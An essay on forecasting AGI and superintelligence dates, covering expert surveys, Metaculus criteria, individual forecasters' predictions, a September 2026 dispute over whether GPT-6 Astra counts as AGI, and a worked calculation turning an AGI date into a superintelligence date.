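Forecasters who want a date usually start from someone else's forecast, and its wording can matter more than the evidence behind it. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when people could build machines to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

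The estimated dates for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every occupation were 69 years apart. They should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Before answering the question about occupations, people estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made them think harder about obstacles.

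Both dates are now mainly of historical interest. They were unstable even then, since a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164.

### Questions with published criteria

Metaculus has two questions about AGI. The easier question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. It must also do well on a test of language understanding and the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to catch it out, score highly on exam and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot.

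In February 2026 the median forecast was about 2027 for the easier question and 2031 for the harder one, according to the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026). For the harder question, the 25th percentile was 2027, and the later forecasts extended past 2035. In 2020, the median for that question was 2060.

Only the easier question tests how efficiently a system learns, and it uses just one old video game. A system could meet the harder criteria without learning anything on the job. It could also fail them because it couldn't build the car, even if it learned every desk job as fast as a person does. The 2031 median is therefore not a forecast of when AI will learn as efficiently as people.

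People give more cautious answers when asked about economic growth. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, helped survey several groups, from the general public to AI researchers. Most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to GDP growth, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

Halperin also looks for signs of AGI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real rates, so they would be near 10% if investors expected growth of 10% a year. Real rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and the release of GPT-6 Astra added little. Share prices are harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived, Nvidia's shares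 fell 2% while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%.

Interest rates show what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. The growth measure also can't detect an AI that has only just become able to learn like a person and hasn't yet affected the economy.

### What individual forecasters have predicted

Individual forecasters give dates for an even wider range of events. In his late 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, would take 5 to 20 years. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition includes intellectual ability that at least matches that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains.

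*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast recorded in July, gives dates for fully automated AI research and development. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government. Christiano wrote in March that existing trends were consistent with "transformative AI" arriving in one to four years.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
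| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028, at even odds |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032, at even odds |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | AI learns flexibly on the job | End of 2028, at even odds |
| Sutskever, late 2025 | AI learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman | About 2030 to 2045 |
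| Patel, December 2025 | Billions of human-like AIs copy and merge what they learn | About 2035 to 2045 |
| Christiano, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2027 to 2030 would fit existing trends |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | 2028 is plausible |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI does all AI research | 2030 or 2031, median |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI beats people at every job | 2033, median |

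Patel's three dates range from 2028 to about 2045, although he gave them within six months of each other. He and Kokotajlo differ by only about four years on when AI will learn on the job. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo says they hardly disagree about the tax milestone, which he considers roughly equivalent to a superhuman programmer. He expected such a programmer in early 2028.

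Their real disagreement is about what happens next. Kokotajlo thinks superhuman programmers will speed up AI research so much that an advance that feels as if it belongs in 2032 will come later in 2028. Evidence about automated research could settle this disagreement in a way that better definitions can't.

The exact event also matters when someone checks whether a forecast has come true. OpenAI says that Astra can fill out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages. But Patel's milestone requires an AI to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, complete the return and send it to the tax authority, all as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also predicted that impressive demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027 would still fall short of this.

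Wiblin moved his dates forward by about a year during 2026. In January he said that fully automated AI research in 2027 would shock him, but by July he could imagine it. He still thinks there is a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s, partly because AI remained much worse at messy work than at well-defined tasks. An AI agent had been running a shop in San Francisco for about three months, and its balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. On AA-Briefcase, a test based on a month of office work, the best model fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

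Newer models may do better at both messy and well-defined tasks, but Wiblin points out that nobody has a good way to measure which kind AI is improving at faster. A forecaster therefore can't predict when AI will be able to run a business by adding a fixed number of years to a date for superhuman programming.

Anthropic's forecast has the earliest date in the table. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI may already meet the standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines.

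### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived.

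Neither man tied the claim to a definition that anyone could check. The Australian publication Information Age reports that Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, often much faster than a person could. Operating a computer quickly does not establish that Astra meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. The company has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant and what the systems had to be smarter at.

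Huang had accepted a more precise definition in March. On a podcast, Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology business and grow it to $1 billion in value, and Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved. He then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company had to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). Huang's September post didn't mention this test. An analyst told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remained hypothetical until someone saw it happen.

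The people who disagreed with Brockman and Huang did not share a definition either. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive abilities. Under that definition, one persistent weakness is enough to rule a system out, and Walsh was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Johnson thought AGI had no stable definition against which to judge Astra, so a high score on any particular test couldn't settle whether it was AGI.

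Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". For Marcus, general intelligence means flexibility in the real world. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, made this more concrete with a list of ten tasks, including writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. They based a bet on such criteria, at 10:1 odds, soon after Brundage left OpenAI in 2024.

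Halperin used the standard of a well-educated adult and said that AI had "absolutely not" reached it. He gave the example of GPT-5.6, an earlier model, which had moved his old playlists to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. That is weak evidence about Astra, which OpenAI designed to work directly inside other software.

ARC Prize applied its own learning definition and declined to call Astra an AGI in a post that Chollet reviewed. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

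Several of these people had something to gain. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Walsh said OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Marcus himself has a bet on the outcome. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said it was "sort of" here or at least close.

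Most forecasters could accept every published fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A forecaster who recorded either "AGI: September 2026" or "not yet" would have learned almost nothing about how well Astra learns a job.

### When it is reasonable to change a definition

People who keep saying "not yet" may have learned that their old definition was wrong, or they may be avoiding an admission that AI has met it. Two questions help to distinguish these:

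1. Did AI meet the old criterion without the consequences that the criterion was supposed to predict?
2. Did the person publish the new criterion before seeing how AI performed on it?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the change is reasonable. Someone who can answer yes only to the first has a good reason to abandon the old definition, but could still have chosen the new one to get the answer they wanted.

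#### Patel's defence

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel defends changing his definition of AGI. He says that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. AI has since acquired general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and reasoning, all of which he had considered sufficient for AGI, but it hasn't automated that much knowledge work. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, and that his old definition was too narrow.

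This is a good answer to the first question. Its main weakness is that Patel is reconstructing what he would have said in 2020, and people often misremember their own earlier views.

He does fairly well on the second question. He proposes defining AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is clear enough to check. He also predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars from AI, but will not have automated all knowledge work. He expects to say then that AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". He is honest to admit this in advance, but X, Y and Z could be anything, so only the 95% figure keeps him from changing the definition again.

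A forecaster can revise their view of what AGI still needs without changing what counts as AGI. If AI learned efficiently on the job but automated only 60% of knowledge work, Patel could look for another missing ability and keep the 95% threshold. But if he changed the threshold after seeing the result, nobody could score his forecast.

Patel's prediction about revenue may come true early. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for combined revenue of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Patel had estimated that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the true figure is $20 trillion, the two companies' revenue would be about 1% of it. That is far from 95% automation, but it is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark that models become more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict.

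The first question also requires deciding how long to wait for the consequences. Patel rejects the explanation that companies are just slow to adopt new technology. He argues that an AI worker with human-level abilities could read all of a firm's files in minutes, and that the firm could copy a worker that had already proved itself instead of taking a risk on a new employee. This is plausible for many office jobs, but less so where the law, the staff or the firm's own secrecy keeps the AI from the data it needs. Forecasters should therefore say beforehand how soon they expect the consequences, perhaps within two years for accounting firms and ten for hospitals.

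A criterion can also fail because its expected consequences occur when it hasn't been met. Late in 2025, programmers began giving AI agents substantial projects to complete alone. Wiblin says that, as far as he could tell, there had been no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles, and that more data and computing were enough. This weakens any forecast that treats efficient learning as necessary for economically important AI, but it doesn't show that AI could automate nearly all office work without learning on the job.

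#### The ARC tests

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as AI improved, and scores from autumn 2026 suggest that the latest version measures something new. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the original puzzles and 81.7% on their harder successor, but only 2.55% on the video games that replaced them. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.82%. Both models met or nearly met the old criterion but still couldn't work out an unfamiliar game.

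By November, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had largely solved the games too, all scoring above 97%. ARC Prize did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra an AGI, because it had said at the test's launch that a top score would not prove a system was one.

It is harder to say whether a top score had the expected consequences, because ARC Prize didn't specify any. If the games were a good sample of human skills, a model that mastered them should soon be able to learn unfamiliar jobs from about as much experience as a person needs. Nobody has yet run a test like the draft milestone. If models with near-perfect scores failed such a test badly, that would be a strong reason to replace the games.

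ARC Prize could pass the second question with its next test if, before testing any leading model, it publishes the threshold and says what a system that reaches it should be able to do. Forecasters should give less weight to a threshold published after the results.

#### A criterion that is too easy

A definition published in advance can still be a poor one. Forrester, a research firm, wrote its criteria for AGI in August 2025 and concluded in September 2026 that AGI had arrived but was barely competent. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. The firm had expected the first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030.

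Forrester deserves credit for writing this down and keeping to it. But a system at Forrester's first stage works "within a specific domain under close supervision", so it doesn't have to meet Forrester's general definition, which requires autonomy across domains. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns at the end of a run, and that collaboration is its weakest ability. Forrester's verdict could therefore hold for a system that would completely fail the draft milestone.

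Forrester criticises Marcus for the opposite fault, arguing that several of his ten tasks describe superintelligence. The task of writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay supports this, since very few well-educated adults could do it. A forecaster who used his list to date AGI would have to allow that AI might become superhuman at research while still failing at comedy.

### A worked translation into a date for superintelligence

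A date for AGI becomes a forecast of superintelligence only when the forecaster adds a lag, the time from one to the other. This depends on how hard later discoveries are and how quickly AI can make them. The forecaster also needs to allow for superintelligence arriving first, for instance because automated researchers build it before any system passes the learning test. The calculation is:

$$P(\text{superintelligence by } t)=(1-q)\sum_m P(M=m)\,P(L\le t-m)+q\,P(F\le t)$$

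M is the date of the milestone, and L is the lag between the milestone and superintelligence. The sum runs over all possible milestone dates, m. q is the chance that superintelligence comes before the milestone, and F is the date of superintelligence in that case.

The following numbers are invented for illustration, although the middle date for the draft desk-job milestone matches Patel's 2032.

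| | Early or short | Middle | Late or long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the milestone | 2028 (30%) | 2032 (40%) | 2040 (30%) |
| Lag to superintelligence | 1 year (25%) | 3 years (50%) | 10 years (25%) |

There is also a 20% chance that superintelligence comes first. In that case it arrives in 2030 or 2035, with equal probability.

Patel explains in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast why the late date is far from the middle one. The computing used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and he argues that this can't continue beyond 2030 because chips, electricity and money would run out. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, so he expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply.

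To find the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, consider first the cases where the milestone comes first. Superintelligence can arrive in time only if the milestone comes in 2028 and the lag is one year, which has a probability of 30% × 25%, or 7.5%. These cases have a weight of 80%, so they contribute 6 percentage points. The cases where superintelligence comes first contribute 20% × 50%, or 10 points, for a total of 16%. Repeating this for later years gives:

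| By the end of | If the milestone comes first | If superintelligence comes first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7.5% | 50% | 16% |
| 2035 | 52.5% | 100% | 62% |
| 2040 | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| 2045 | 92.5% | 100% | 94% |

Leaving out the cases where superintelligence comes first would cut the estimate for 2030 by more than half but hardly change the one for 2045. Those cases matter most to someone who has to prepare for early dates.

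The calculation treats the milestone's date and the lag as independent, but whatever brings the milestone early, such as rapid progress in automated research, would probably also shorten the lag. If every one-year lag followed a milestone in 2028, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 would rise from 16% to 30%, even though the distributions for the date and the lag would each be unchanged.

#### Changing only the definition

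Suppose the forecaster keeps the same beliefs about the world but uses a different definition of AGI. A loose definition might require a system only to match people's efficiency in unfamiliar video games, which Astra did in 2026. A strict one might also require it to learn physical jobs and to match the most talented human learners. Assume a system would meet the strict definition two years after the draft milestone.

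None of this changes the date of superintelligence, so the lag has to change instead:

| Definition of AGI | Median date, if it comes first | Chance that superintelligence comes first | Median lag otherwise | Median date of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people in unfamiliar games | 2026 | 0% | 9 years | 2035 |
| Learns desk jobs as well as a median newcomer | 2032 | 20% | 3 years | 2035 |
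| Learns all jobs as well as the best people | 2034 | 40% | 1 year | 2035 |

Under a stricter definition, AGI comes later, the lag is shorter, and superintelligence is more likely to come first. With the strict definition, superintelligence also comes first in every case where it arrives only one year after the draft milestone, because no system has met the strict definition by then. Those cases have a probability of 80% × 25%, or 20%, which raises the total probability that superintelligence comes first from 20% to 40%.

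A common mistake is to combine the AGI date from one definition with the lag to superintelligence from another. A forecaster who saw that AI had matched people at unfamiliar games in 2026, and added the three-year lag for desk jobs, would expect superintelligence in 2029, six years too early on these assumptions. Adding the nine-year lag for games to the strict definition's date of 2034 would give 2043, eight years too late. Even when the definitions match, the median date plus the median lag doesn't always equal the median date for superintelligence, so it is safer to combine the full distributions.

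Forecasts also depend on how superintelligence is defined. If it means one system that can do every job competently, pooled learning might produce it soon after the draft milestone. If it means an intellect much better than the best people in practically every field, as Bostrom proposed, the lag could be several years longer.

The same adjustment applies to published forecasts. A system that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, as in Anthropic's forecast, would already be close to Bostrom's standard, so the lag before superintelligence should be short. Forrester's "competent" AGI still needs close supervision, so its lag should be much longer. Metaculus's harder question is more difficult to adjust because it requires a robot to build a model car, and a system could become superintelligent at research before anyone had taught it to do that. A forecaster who starts from the 2031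 median should therefore give considerable weight to the possibility that superintelligence comes first.
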